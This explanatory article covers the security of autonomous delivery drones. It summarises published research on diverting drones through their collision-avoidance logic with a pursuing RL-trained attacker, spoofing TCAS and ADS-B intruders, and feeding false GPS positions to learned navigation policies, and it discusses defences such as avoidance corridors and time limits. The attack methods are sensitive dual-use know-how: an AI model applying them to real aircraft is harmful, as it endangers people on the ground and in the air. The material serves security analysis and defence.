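# Hijacking autonomous delivery drones and assuring learned flight controllers

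## How delivery drones navigate and what hijacking means

A delivery drone is an unmanned aircraft that carries a small package from a depot to a customer's address. Nobody steers it, and for most of the trip it flies beyond its operator's visual line of sight (BVLOS), so onboard software has to hold the course, find obstacles and keep clear of other aircraft. Hijacking such a drone means making it follow a course that an attacker has chosen. The attacker can do this without breaking into the software, because the software works out its course from sensor readings, and anyone who controls those readings or the things in front of the sensors controls part of the course.

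Companies running such services include Amazon, whose drone is the MK30; Alphabet's subsidiary Wing; and Zipline, which began by delivering blood in Rwanda. Amazon said in 2026 that its drones fly nearly 6,000 times a day and had delivered hundreds of thousands of packages so far that year, according to Mint. The daily figure may count packages rather than flights, but the two should be close, since an MK30 normally makes one delivery per flight. The rate must also be recent, because 6,000 a day would come to more than two million over a whole year. Amazon has also proposed up to 1,000 delivery flights a day from each of four sites around Detroit, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) cleared the plan on environmental grounds in its *Finding of No Significant Impact/Record of Decision* (2026). Martin's *Pie From the Sky*, an older post on the chipmaker Nvidia's blog, gave Zipline's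 total as more than 850,000 deliveries and its worldwide rate as one every 70 seconds, or about 1,200 a day.

### One flight through the software

Amazon (2019) described the whole delivery process, from order to landing, in a petition to the FAA for the MK27, the model before the MK30. Details may have changed since, but the FAA's 2026 description of an MK30 flight has the same outline.

Before a flight, planning software takes in the customer's location, the weight of the package, the weather, air traffic, airspace limits and the constraints of the take-off and landing sites. It produces a trajectory in three dimensions plus time that avoids known obstacles and places such as hospitals and open-air crowds. Wing lists similar inputs for its planner, including local weather, terrain and airspace maps, and other drone activity. Neither company describes this step as learned, meaning produced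 by training on data, and it needn't be, because there are long-established, hand-written methods for finding a short path through a map with forbidden areas. The weakness is that the map can go out of date. In Tolleson, Arizona, in October 2025, Amazon's ground crew scanned the area for obstructions at about 06:58, a crane went up after 07:30, and two MK30 drones hit it later that morning, according to the federal record in NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N579PA* (2025).

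In the air, the software first needs to establish where the drone is. A satellite navigation receiver gives a position, and inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation. These readings enter the state estimator, the software that combines them into one estimate of position, speed and attitude (which way the aircraft is tilted and pointing). The Kalman filter, the standard textbook method, first predicts the new position from the old one and the measured motion, then corrects the prediction:

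new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

In this one-dimensional version, K is a number between 0 and 1 that is larger when the designers expect the measurement to be more accurate. If the prediction is 100 metres along the route, the satellite fix is 104 metres and K is 0.25, the estimate is 101 metres. None of this requires training. Amazon's petition names satellite navigation as the primary source, with other onboard sensors as a backup for landing safely when the satellite signal degrades. It refers to a confidentially filed flight manual for the details. But a backup that takes over when the signal degrades may not take over when the signal is false, because reception can still seem excellent.

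The estimate covers only the drone itself. Perception software turns images, distance measurements or sound into a description of the surroundings, such as an aircraft to the left or a person standing in the yard below. Amazon, Wing and Zipline all say they use machine learning at this stage.

That description, the state estimate and the planned route then go into the detect-and-avoid software, which finds other aircraft and keeps the drone clear of them. The software outputs either the planned course or a changed one. A drone can get its information about other aircraft from its own cameras or microphones, or from ADS-B, a system in which crewed aircraft broadcast their satellite-derived position to anyone in range. Most of the more than 1,000 FAA waivers for BVLOS flight rely on receiving ADS-B, according to *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a study by the US Government Accountability Office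 (GAO) that concentrated on drones under 55 pounds. The MK30 weighs about 78 pounds. GAO also found that the common technologies only detect other aircraft, leaving a human operator to order the avoidance manoeuvre, while some drones carry software that makes the manoeuvre by itself. Standardised versions of such software include ACAS Xu, which issues turn advisories to unmanned aircraft.

In Amazon's 2019 design, the outputs of the sensing algorithms are "deterministically mapped to a predefined safe action". The detector may be learned, but a fixed rule determines what the drone does after a detection. This helps both engineers and attackers predict the aircraft's behaviour.

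The last step on board is motor control, in which a controller uses the desired course and estimated attitude to set each motor's speed many times a second. Engineers have written such controllers by hand for decades, and researchers have also trained neural networks as controllers. Amazon says the MK30 has a "primary flight control algorithm" and a separate computer that monitors it. If the monitor detects an anomaly, it can switch control to a backup controller and start a return home. In its account of safety testing, Amazon says it also deliberately stops one of the six motors to check that the drone can stay in the air and return. It is unclear from either description whether the flight control algorithm is learned.

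A person on the ground supervises the drone, receiving telemetry, weather and traffic information and sending back only a few commands. In Amazon's 2019 petition, the operator could order the drone to return or land, or could call off a delivery, but could not directly change its heading, speed or altitude, or force a delivery that the software had aborted. Amazon proposed to begin with one operator per drone and to assign more drones to each operator with FAA approval. Wing's *Do delivery drones have cameras?* describes pilots who each oversee several drones. An older page by X, the Alphabet laboratory, states that no one receives a live camera feed. The lack of video limits the errors a supervisor can catch. If the position in the telemetry comes from the drone's own state estimator, an error in the estimate can make an off-course drone appear on course on the supervisor's screen.

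The chain runs again at the customer's address, close to people. The MK30 descends, checks the area and drops the package from about 13 feet. The FAA's noise analysis assumes that nobody comes within 16.4 feet of the delivery point, because the drone automatically cancels the delivery if someone does.

### What the operators disclose about learned components

Amazon's page on the MK30 describes machine-learning algorithms trained to identify people, animals, obstacles and other aircraft. In comments on the pending US rules for BVLOS flight, Amazon says it meets the detect-and-avoid requirement with onboard computer vision that can detect planes, helicopters, balloons and paragliders whether or not they broadcast a position. An earlier Amazon post describes a previous drone that used stereo vision, which computes distance geometrically from several camera views, to find static objects such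 as chimneys, and learned algorithms to find moving ones. To check that the landing area was clear, that drone ran stereo vision in parallel with networks trained to recognise people and animals from above. This pairing matters for security because a pattern that fools a trained network doesn't automatically fool a geometric calculation. Amazon's description of the MK30 doesn't make clear whether it keeps the same pairing.

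Wing describes learned vision models that sort the ground below into categories such as roads and trees, a technique called semantic segmentation. Other sensors measure distances to build a three-dimensional map of the delivery zone. If a car is in the way, the drone shifts sideways before it lowers the package. According to AVweb's *Wing To Evaluate New Nvidia AI For Delivery Drones*, the fleet carries a small Nvidia computer for such work, and Wing plans to test a faster one for "perception and reasoning". Neither company specifies in that article what "reasoning" would cover in flight. Wing's post on cameras is about the delivery zone and gives no method for detecting other aircraft.

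Zipline's older fixed-wing drone, the P1, detects other aircraft by sound, using eight microphones along its wing. The software first calculates the direction of the sound. If two microphones are a distance d apart, sound travels at speed c, and the sound reaches one microphone a time t after the other, then the angle θ between the source's direction and straight ahead satisfies sin θ = c × t / d. Trained networks then distinguish aircraft from wind noise. A tracker maintains many hypotheses about where each aircraft is and how it is moving, and discards those that new sound contradicts.Tracking results feed a motion planner, which has the drone stay on course, deviate or return home. This description comes from the company's own account in sUAS News' *Zipline* (2023), to which the outlet later attached a letter from a rival firm, SARA, disputing Zipline's story of how the technology came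 about. Zipline describes the detection stage as learned but doesn't specify whether the planner is. For the newer P2, which hovers and lowers a small "droid" on a tether, Martin mentions one computer that fuses sensor data and a second in the droid, but doesn't specify which functions are learned.

According to public accounts, all three companies use learned perception in commercial service, and its outputs can change where a drone goes. The accounts don't include network architectures, training sets or error rates for the learned parts, and none describes a single network that turns sensor data into motor commands. Many published attack experiments target that kind of network, on research drones or in simulation. Their results apply to a commercial drone only to the extent that the attacked part resembles something in that drone.

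### Policies, rewards and perturbations

A policy is the rule that maps what a drone observes to its next action. It can be a few lines of code ("if another aircraft is too close, descend") or a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A learned controller is a flight or navigation policy produced by training rather than written by hand.

One common way to train such a policy is reinforcement learning. It needs three ingredients. The state is the situation the drone is in, for example its position, its speed and the distance to the nearest wall. The action is what the policy puts out, say a turn of ten degrees. The reward is a number that scores the result, perhaps +1 for each metre gained towards the customer and −100 for touching anything. Training runs through a great many flights, usually simulated, and adjusts the parameters so as to raise the expected total

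r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …

where r₁ is the first reward, r₂ the next, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy that scores well has learned to do what the reward paid for, in the situations that the training contained. Its score is no guarantee about situations that training left out, and an attacker will go looking for those.

A more important gap here is between the true state and the flying policy's observation of it. When a wall is 6 metres away, the policy receives only a sensor reading of 6.0. An adversarial perturbation is a bounded change to that input, chosen to make the output wrong. The policy receives o + δ instead of the true observation o, and the attacker can choose any δ whose size is at most ε. If ε is half a metre, the attacker can make the wall appear anywhere from 5.5 to 6.5 metres away, and will pick the distance that produces the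 worst turn.

An attacker who shifts one sensor's reading by half a metre may achieve little. Cameras are more exposed, because an image contains hundreds of thousands of numbers and the attacker can change each of them slightly. The simplest possible network multiplies every pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. Changing each pixel by at most ε can shift the total by as much as ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and that sum grows with the number of pixels. A change too faint for a person to notice can therefore have a large effect on the output. Real networks aren't this simple, but the same arithmetic explains much of their sensitivity. Any robustness claim must also state ε, the largest error it covers, because a controller that withstands errors of half a metre may fail at two metres.

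How well an attacker can choose δ depends on what they know about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's internal parameters and can calculate which small change to the input does the most damage. An example is a researcher who downloads an open-source obstacle-avoidance network and attacks it. In a black-box attack, the attacker does not have the parameters. They must learn from the drone's behaviour, for instance by noting which way it turns when objects approach from different sides, or prepare the attack on a similar model and hope it transfers. Amazon said in 2019 that it develops its software in-house, so an outsider would normally face the black-box case. White-box results are still useful as a pessimistic bound, because parameters can leak and insiders already have them.

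Fooling a network once doesn't necessarily divert the drone. A flight controller works in a closed loop with the drone, so each action changes the next observation. The controller may recover from one bad camera frame when it processes the following frames, but a small error that persists can build up because the controller keeps steering to correct a deviation that isn't there. Two experiments with the same error rate on single images can therefore produce very different flight paths, so the flight path is needed to determine whether a hijack occurred.

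### Three routes to a hijack

The most familiar way to hijack a drone is to take over its command link or its software. The defences are the same as for any networked computer: encryption, authentication, and control over who may install code. Amazon's 2019 design also restricts what the link can carry, so someone who captured the operator's console could end flights early but could not directly control heading, speed or altitude. An attacker who altered the flight software would not be limited in this way.

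A second method of hijacking manipulates what the drone senses and leaves its software unchanged. Spoofing means supplying a sensor or receiver with false signals that it accepts as real, such as false satellite signals that shift the position estimate. If the drone is on its route but the estimate places it 10 metres to the east, a correctly working controller steers it 10 metres west, off the route. Images can also mislead the drone. If the perception software mislabels a printed pattern, the drone acts on a false description of a real object.

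An attacker can also provoke a drone by creating a situation that it perceives correctly and reacts to as its designers intended. For example, a drone that gives way to aircraft will give way to one that an attacker has deliberately put in its path. The attacker needs a fair idea of the avoidance rule but doesn't need to know any network's parameters. Deceived sensors and provoked reactions are the main subject here because protecting the link and the code stops neither.

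False signals and real objects call for different defences. A drone may be able to detect a false satellite signal by comparing its satellite fix with its inertial sensors. Comparing two cameras doesn't help against a real aircraft, because both detect it correctly. The only remaining defence is to choose a reaction that avoids the aircraft without taking the drone into another object.

During a test flight at Pendleton, Oregon, in February 2025, Amazon staff deliberately placed a cart in the delivery area, and an employee flew a second drone over an MK30 hovering above it. The MK30 detected the other drone, descended and struck the cart. After coming to a stop on the ground, it made an unplanned vertical climb, began to oscillate and crashed. The operator reported no mechanical failure or malfunction before the accident. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation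 Final Report* (2025) gives the probable cause as a failure to keep clear of an obstacle. The second drone's presence was enough to bring the MK30 down onto the cart, without anyone tampering with its software or sending it a false signal. However, this was a single experimental flight with no attacker or customer involved, and the report doesn't identify the sensor or algorithm that detected the second drone.

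## Diverting a drone through its collision-avoidance system

The drone that an employee flew over the MK30 at Pendleton provoked one reaction. A hijacker would need to provoke a series of reactions to steer the target to a chosen place. Researchers have done this in simulation to a delivery drone with ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that always gives the same advice in the same situation.

### How ACAS Xu chooses a turn

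ACAS Xu belongs to ACAS X, a family of systems intended to replace TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on airliners. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports that RTCA, a US standards body for aviation equipment, accepted ACAS X as the successor in 2018. The airliner version tells pilots to climb or descend, whereas ACAS Xu tells an unmanned aircraft to turn left or right. *Reward Function Optimization of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Collision Avoidance System* (2022) lists ACAS Xu as the version for large unmanned aircraft and ACAS sXu as the version for smaller ones. A drone with a small package would more plausibly carry sXu or its manufacturer's own system. Experiments on ACAS Xu therefore test a type of rule, and their results may not hold for any particular delivery drone.

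The rule considers the aircraft carrying the system, called the ownship, and another aircraft, called the intruder. *Autonomous drone interception with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bertoin, Gauffriau and colleagues, 2022) describes an encounter between them with five numbers.

| Input | Meaning | Can the intruder change it? |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | Distance between the two aircraft | Yes |
| θ | Direction of the intruder, measured from the ownship's heading | Yes |
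| ψ | Heading of the intruder, measured from the ownship's heading | Yes |
| v_own | Speed of the ownship | No |
| v_int | Speed of the intruder | Yes |

*Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization* (2021) describes two further inputs to ACAS Xu, the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation and the system's previous advice. The output is one of five advisories. "Clear of conflict" means the drone needn't turn. The other four are weak left and right turns at 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left and right turns at 3.

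Engineers compute all this advice before the drone ever flies. They use dynamic programming, a method that works backwards from the end of an encounter and gives every advisory a score in every situation. In its standard form, the score of advisory a in situation s is

Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min Q(s′, a′)

The immediate cost, c, is large for a near-collision and small for an unnecessary turn. P is the probability that situation s′ comes next, and the sum runs over every possible s′. The minimum is the cost of continuing from s′ with the best advisory. In flight, the drone only has to look up its situation in the resulting tables and follow the advisory with the lowest score. The tables take up about 5 gigabytes, too much for many small drones, so some researchers have trained neural networks to replace them.

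P requires a model of how intruders move. A probability describes an ordinary pilot's movements reasonably well, because that pilot is flying somewhere for reasons unrelated to the drone, but it poorly describes a pilot who watches the drone turn away and then deliberately closes in again.

### How an intruder can steer

Four of the five geometric inputs depend on where the intruder is and how it flies. Because the tables are fixed, an intruder that can produce a particular combination of inputs can also produce the corresponding turn. The method works best on a drone that follows the collision-avoidance system's advice promptly and exactly.

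Suppose a drone is flying north at 20 metres per second and an intruder on its right causes a strong left turn. After ten seconds at 3 degrees per second, the drone's heading is 30 degrees west of north, and it is moving west at 20 × sin 30° = 10 metres per second. If the intruder now leaves, the advisory returns to clear of conflict and the drone turns back towards its customer after a short delay. If the intruder stays close enough to hold the drone on the new heading for another minute, the drone moves 600 metres further west. The hard part for a hijacker is therefore having to keep up with the drone and keep creating conflicts.

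### The simulated hijacking

Bertoin and colleagues built a simulator with two aircraft moving in two dimensions. The target is a delivery drone that flies at a constant 400 feet per second towards a delivery area. It follows ACAS Xu whenever there is a conflict and otherwise turns back towards its destination. The attacker is a second drone that tries to bring the target into a separate interception area. It influences the target only through its own position, heading and speed, and carries no weapon or transmitter.

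The attacker's policy is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. At every step it receives the positions and velocities of both drones, the locations of both areas and the latest ACAS Xu advisory, then chooses a change of speed and heading. The researchers trained it for 6 million steps with the TD3 algorithm, in which two other networks each estimate how much reward will follow an action. The algorithm uses the lower estimate because a policy otherwise learns to favor actions whose rewards are overestimated.

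The reward depends on d, the target's distance from the interception area. At step n it is

rₙ = rₙ₋₁ + (dₙ₋₁ − dₙ)

provided that the target is now closer to the interception area than at any earlier moment of the flight, and is not closer than ever before to its delivery area. Otherwise the reward drops to zero. If the target comes 100 feet closer on each of three successive steps, the attacker collects 100, then 200, then 300. An interruption puts it back to zero, so a direct diversion pays much better than a meandering one. (The published formula has the subtraction the other way round, which would penalise progress. The explanation beside it describes a reward that grows as the target approaches, so this is presumably a misprint.)

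Bertoin and colleagues trained three attackers with different top speeds and tested them in 100,000 simulated flights with varied starting positions. The last column of the table applies their formula for an attacker's reach, explained below, to a target 2 kilometres from its delivery area.

| Attacker's top speed | Ratio to target's speed | Successful hijackings | Reach at 2 km |
|---|---|---|---|
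| 300 ft/s | 0.75 | Almost none | 1.5 km |
| 600 ft/s | 1.5 | 37% or 34% | 3 km |
| 1,000 ft/s | 2.5 | 94% | 5 km |

The paper gives the middle result as 37% in a table and 34% in the text, so about a third of the attempts succeeded either way. With 100,000 flights, chance would move a figure of this size by only a few tenths of a percentage point, so the difference must come from separate runs or an error.

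To see where an attacker has to start, the researchers compared the results with a disc around the delivery area, whose radius is

R = (attacker's top speed / target's speed) × target's distance from delivery

The time the target needs to reach its customer is its remaining distance divided by its speed, and R is how far the attacker can fly in that time. An attacker that starts inside the disc can therefore reach the delivery area before the target. The 600 and 1,000 ft/s attackers almost always succeeded from inside their discs, and sometimes from slightly outside. Many of the failures probably came from random starting positions too far away for the attacker to arrive in time, so the 37% figure underestimates the danger from an attacker who can choose where to wait.

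The 300 ft/s attacker also has a disc, with a radius of 1.5 kilometres in the example, but it almost never succeeded even from inside it. It can meet the target from there, but the target flies 100 feet per second faster and soon leaves it behind after the first avoidance turn. The advisory then returns to clear of conflict, and the target resumes its delivery. In one successful flight, the 600 ft/s attacker flew to the target at full speed, slowed to roughly the target's speed to push it more precisely, and occasionally accelerated above 400 feet per second to keep influencing it.

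The 1,000 ft/s attacker failed mainly when the target began too close to its delivery area for the attacker to intervene in time, or when the delivery area lay between the target and the interception area. Bertoin and colleagues suspect that a better-tuned reward would help in the second case. That seems right, because their reward is zero whenever the target gets closer to its delivery area than it has been before. An attacker trained with a different reward could do better, so 94% isn't an upper limit even within this simulator.

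### What the simulation leaves out

The simulated speeds are unrealistic for delivery drones. The target flies at 400 feet per second, or about 440 kilometres per hour, which is several times a delivery drone's speed, and the fastest attacker flies at about nine-tenths of the speed of sound. The attacker's agility is even less realistic. It can change its heading by up to 90 degrees in one step, which the simulator's position formula implies lasts one second. At 600 feet per second, that turn would require an acceleration of about 29 times gravity. The speed ratios are easier to match, since a pursuer needs to fly at only 45 metres per second to have a ratio of 1.5 against a drone flying at 30. But the ACAS Xu tables use absolute distances and speeds, so a slower chase with the same ratio may not end the same way.

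The simulated target also turns too sharply. A weak turn is 0.15 radians per step and a strong one 0.3, or about 8.6 and 17 degrees, nearly six times the standard ACAS Xu rates. Sharper turns let the attacker divert the target more with each conflict, but they also help the target return to its route, and it is unclear which effect matters more.

Both drones move in a two-dimensional space with no buildings, wind or other traffic. Bertoin and colleagues argue that adding a third dimension wouldn't necessarily make the learning task harder, but they left this for future work. The attacker also knows exactly where both drones are and where the package is going. A real attacker would have to estimate the drones' positions and find out or guess the destination.

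For a delivery service, the simulation's most important omission is a limit on how many times the drone will turn away from an intruder and then try again to reach its customer. The drone has no permitted corridor, battery reserve or rule for abandoning a delivery, and nobody supervises it. The P1 can respond to other aircraft by returning home, and an operator could order a return in Amazon's 2019 design. Returning home would have cut short many of the simulated hijackings. The experiment shows that a fast enough intruder can control the course of a drone that has no limit on avoidance. It doesn't measure how often an attacker would succeed against a drone in commercial service.

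### When the victim is also a neural network

In this simulation, the attacker was a learned policy and the victim followed tables. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) introduced the idea of training one policy to exploit another through behaviour alone, although its victims were also learned. Earlier attacks on learned policies had mostly added adversarial perturbations to the victim's input. Gleave and colleagues pointed out that a real-world attacker usually can't alter that input directly, but can move around where the victim will observe it.

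They tested this on simulated robots in two-player games. In one game, a humanoid runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. The victims had trained against copies of their opponents for at least 680 million steps. The researchers froze each victim and trained an adversary against it for 20 million steps, without access to the victim's parameters. A normal blocker beat the runner in 47% of games. The adversary won 86%, though it never stood up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched.

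To find out why, Gleave and colleagues gave the runner a fixed, false reading of the blocker's position, so it couldn't see what the blocker did. The blind runner won 99% of its games against the adversary, although it did worse than before against a normal blocker. So the adversary had been winning through what the runner observed. Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the result, because blockers that moved at random or lay still won less than 1% of games. In a sumo game, however, the adversary did worse than normal opponents against two of the three humanoid victims. It also had far less success between four-legged robots, whose bodies are described by fewer numbers, which left the adversary less to manipulate.

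The runner collapsed because of a mistake that a better policy would avoid, whereas a drone that turns away from an approaching aircraft is working as intended. Gleave and colleagues chose purely competitive games because of this distinction, noting that even the best possible policy may be exploitable in a cooperative activity such as driving. Collision avoidance is cooperative in the same sense, since each aircraft gives way on the assumption that the other's operator also wants to avoid a collision. Replacing the ACAS Xu tables with a learned controller wouldn't remove that weakness, and it could add mistakes like the runner's.

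Later work has also studied attacks on learned controllers in aviation. *Explainable and Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Mobility* (2022) simulates attacks on a learned controller that keeps aircraft apart. The attacks were timed using the controller's own estimates of the value of each action. Attacking 25% of the time steps raised the collision rate as much as attacking every step, and 10% was enough to match the full attack on three other measures. This attacker needs the controller's internal estimates, whereas the attacking drone in Bertoin's simulator needed only to watch and move. In *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches* (2023), an attacking drone carries printed images that steer a learned victim, a method that depends on the victim's camera.

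### False intruders in airliner systems

An attacker can make a false aircraft appear to TCAS and ACAS X because both detect other aircraft largely by radio, and the messages carry no proof of who sent them. In *Understanding Realistic Attacks on Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues (2020) ran the standardised ACAS X code for airliners on 6,000 real flight paths around six airports and, for each path, searched for the false aircraft that caused the most serious alerts.

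In 44% of the flights, the attack produced at least one resolution advisory, an instruction to climb, descend or level off. The share was 79% among flights that stayed within the lower altitudes the researchers had predicted to be vulnerable. The longest alert in a flight typically lasted 25 seconds, and a successful attack moved the aircraft about 590 feet from its original altitude on average. That change could set off further alerts in busy airspace, where waiting aircraft may circle only 1,000 feet above one another.

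Smith and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the attacker could not control the aircraft's path in detail, whereas Bertoin's attacker could. Differences between the two experiments probably explain this. Smith's false aircraft flew a preset straight line, while Bertoin's attacker adjusted its position after every turn the target made. The airliner system also gives vertical instructions and coordinates with real aircraft nearby, which makes the outcome harder to predict. Airliners also have pilots who can intervene. In an earlier simulator study that Smith and colleagues cite, crews who thought the system was malfunctioning tended to reduce its sensitivity or switch it to standby. That ends the attack but also removes protection from real collisions. A drone without a pilot needs some other way to stop following its collision-avoidance system.

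It is disputed whether anyone has attacked an airliner in this way. In *On a Collision Course*, Longo, Strohmeier and colleagues demonstrated attacks on TCAS with a certified aircraft test system. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) then issued an advisory, *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II*, in January 2025. CISA confirms that false signals can trigger resolution advisories and offers no mitigation for this, but judges an attack outside a laboratory unlikely and lists no known case. Longo, Ratto and colleagues reject that assessment in a 2026 paper. They analysed public flight data from a series of unexplained alerts, found a pattern consistent with a false aircraft, and reproduced that kind of attack experimentally. Their proposed method for locating the transmitter uses the alerts that the affected aircraft broadcast, and had a median error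 of 855 metres in simulation.

A pattern in the signals can't establish what the sender intended. In March 2025, aircraft near Washington National Airport received ten false resolution advisories, and three broke off their landings. The FAA traced the alerts to counter-drone equipment operated by the Secret Service, according to a letter from two members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that Senator Ted Cruz blamed the Secret Service and the Navy and called the effect inadvertent. The Secret Service denied involvement, according to Flying's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts*.

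The lack of confirmed attacks offers little reassurance, because the authorities have limited means of detecting them. GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026) found that the FAA had no defined capability to detect all such radio threats in real time. The FAA can investigate incidents only after someone reports them, according to AVweb's *GAO Flags FAA Jamming, Spoofing Gaps*.

False intruders matter for delivery drones because many operators rely on ADS-B broadcasts, which are also unauthenticated. The finding that an attacker must fly faster than its target applies to physical aircraft. Physical performance doesn't limit a false aircraft's speed, so a drone's own speed may not protect it if it manoeuvres on broadcasts alone. Neither Bertoin's nor Smith's experiment tests a small drone under those conditions.

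### Limiting how far an intruder can push

A designer can set a firm limit on the diversion by restricting where avoidance turns may lead. Suppose a drone may stray up to 200 metres from its route and must brake at the edge. If it flies at 20 metres per second and slows by 4 metres per second each second, it stops within 20² / (2 × 4) = 50 metres, so an intruder can divert it by at most about 250 metres. This holds only if the drone knows its true position and obeys the limit even when the intruder is still close. The drone therefore needs a safe response other than turning away, such as hovering or descending. Descending is also risky, as the collision with the cart at Pendleton shows.

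Another option is to limit the time a drone may spend on avoidance during one flight. With an allowance of 60 seconds, a drone flying at 20 metres per second can cover no more than 1,200 metres while following avoidance advice. After that it has to give up the delivery. An intruder can also follow the drone and push it off course on the way home, so the allowance has to include the return flight, and the drone has to land at a suitable site once the allowance runs out. Both limits make it easier for an attacker to force cancellations, but a cancelled delivery is usually much less harmful than a drone under someone else's control.

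A drone can guard against false intruders by checking a broadcast position with a camera, microphone or radar before it makes a large detour. It can't ignore every aircraft it fails to confirm, since a real one may be behind cloud or out of the sensor's range. Smith and colleagues see a similar problem with cryptographic authentication, which could leave aircraft unable to avoid each other when a message fails to verify. It would also require a redesign of the radio links. A sensible compromise is to let the drone make a small, brief manoeuvre for an unconfirmed intruder but require confirmation for anything larger or longer.

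Bertoin and colleagues attribute the weakness they found to predictability, so one possible defense is to choose at random between turns that are about equally safe. This would make it harder for an attacker to steer the drone precisely. But every safe turn still leads away from danger, and an attacker who reacts to each turn can correct for unexpected ones. Random choices would also complicate certification and coordination with other aircraft.

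They also propose training the avoidance policy and the attacker against each other, so that the policy learns to resist. Gleave and colleagues tried a simple version of this with their runner. Retraining cut the original adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%, but a new adversary trained against the improved runner won at least as often as the first had before retraining. The new adversary had to trip the runner physically instead of confusing it. Retraining a drone's policy might likewise rule out the easiest attacks, but unlike a corridor or a time allowance, it does not limit how far the next attacker can push the drone.

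## Feeding false sensor readings to a learned controller

A corridor limits how far an intruder can push a drone only if the drone's position estimate is right. An attacker who can falsify the sensor readings used for that estimate doesn't need a second aircraft.

### The attack as a bounded optimisation

Let s be the true observation, a list of numbers such as the distances to obstacles and the bearing to the destination, and let π(s) be the policy's action. An attacker who wants a particular action a*, say a hard left turn, looks for the change δ that solves

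minimise ‖π(s + δ) − a*‖, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The double bars stand for size. The attacker minimises the gap between the drone's action and the one they want, while keeping the change to the readings within the bound ε. If the minimum is zero, the attacker can get exactly the action they want.

The sensor changes that a bound ε allows depend on how their size is measured. Suppose the drone has 16 distance readings and ε is 0.5 metres. If size means the largest change to any one reading, the attacker can shift all 16 by 0.5 metres. If it means the square root of the sum of the squared changes, an attacker who shifts all 16 equally can move each by only 0.5 / √16 = 0.125 metres. A controller that withstands an error of 0.5 metres by the second measure may fail against the same error by the first.

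Many experiments give the attacker the easier task of causing any harmful action. In *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective*, Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used white-box attacks on policies that drive a simulated car, with the same bound on the changes for every method. The table gives the car's average reward, so a lower number means a more harmful attack.

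| Task | No attack | Simplest attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 26.0 | 23.1 | 20.0 |
| Drive in a circle | 42.1 | 40.9 | 33.4 |
| Press buttons | 9.1 | 7.5 | 5.4 |

The simplest attack did little because the policy chooses from a continuous range of speeds and steering angles. If an attack makes the policy avoid one steering angle, the policy can often use a neighbouring angle that is nearly as good. The strongest attack shifted the probabilities of all the policy's actions together, which left fewer good alternatives nearby. Even so, the car kept more than half its reward in every task. These results measure disruption rather than hijacking, because a lower reward doesn't show where the car went.

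The effect of an attack depends on which readings it changes as well as how much it changes them. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a simulated four-wheeled robot. The robot still reached its goal when the attack spread the change evenly over all its readings. When the attack concentrated the same total change on the readings from in front of the robot, it ran into hazards and never reached its goal.

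### From one wrong action to a wrong course

Over a whole flight, the attacker chooses a change at every step, and each one affects where the drone is at the next:

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, π(sₜ + δₜ))

Here f stands for the physics of the aircraft and its surroundings. A hijacker wants the drone to end up as close as possible to a chosen place. The best change to the sensor readings at a given moment may therefore have little immediate effect but bring the drone to a situation where the policy is easier to mislead. Zhang and colleagues point out that attacks borrowed from image recognition don't account for this, because they treat each observation as if it had no effect on the next.

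Small errors add up when no later reading reveals them. Suppose a drone flies at 20 metres per second and one false reading turns it 2 degrees off course. After a tenth of a second it is 7 centimetres to the side, the next correct reading shows the deviation, and the controller steers back. If the heading reading stays wrong by 2 degrees and nothing else reveals the drift, the drone moves sideways at 20 × sin 2° = 0.7 metres per second and is 42 metres off course after a minute. A correct position reading would reveal the error long before then. If the position reading is false, the controller loses the measurement it normally uses to detect other errors.

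Some simple geometry shows how a false position changes a drone's course. Suppose the destination is straight ahead at a distance d, and the state estimator places the drone 10 metres to the right of where it really is. The navigation software then calculates that the destination lies to the left, at an angle θ given by

tan θ = 10 / d

The angle θ is 5.7 degrees if the error begins when the destination is 100 metres ahead, and 26.6 degrees if the same error begins when it is 20 metres ahead. A drone that only steers for its destination will end up 10 metres to the left of it in both cases. But a learned policy may use the bearing for more than the final approach, such as helping to determine which side of a tree the drone passes. A turn of 26.6 degrees could then change that choice, and the resulting path could differ by much more than 10 metres.

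### A false position against a visible obstacle

Jung, Hong and Yoon (2025), in *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV*, tested how a learned policy behaves when it receives a false GPS position but accurate information about the obstacle in front of it. They used a simulated drone and trained its policy with TD3, the algorithm that Bertoin and colleagues used for their attacking drone.

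The policy has a structure that Jung and colleagues found in most recent designs of this kind. It takes in a depth image, in which each pixel gives the distance to whatever is visible there. Several convolutional layers slide small filters across the image to pick out shapes, reducing it to a shorter list of features. The network then adds two numbers to this list, the distance to the destination and its bearing relative to the drone's heading. Further layers turn the combined list into a speed and a change of heading.

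The drone computes both extra numbers from its position estimate. It knows its destination's coordinates from the start of the mission, subtracts its estimated position and converts the result into a distance and a bearing. False satellite signals can therefore change both numbers without altering the depth image.

A drone with a clear view of a wall can still fly into it because of an error in its position data. Jung and colleagues attribute this to the network having to reach the destination and avoid obstacles at the same time. If the destination is in front of the wall, the drone should keep flying towards the wall for a while, but if the destination is behind it, the drone should go round. The depth image is the same in both cases, so the network has to learn to react differently to the same wall depending on the distance to the destination. A false distance can therefore make the drone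 approach the wall as it correctly would for a nearer destination.

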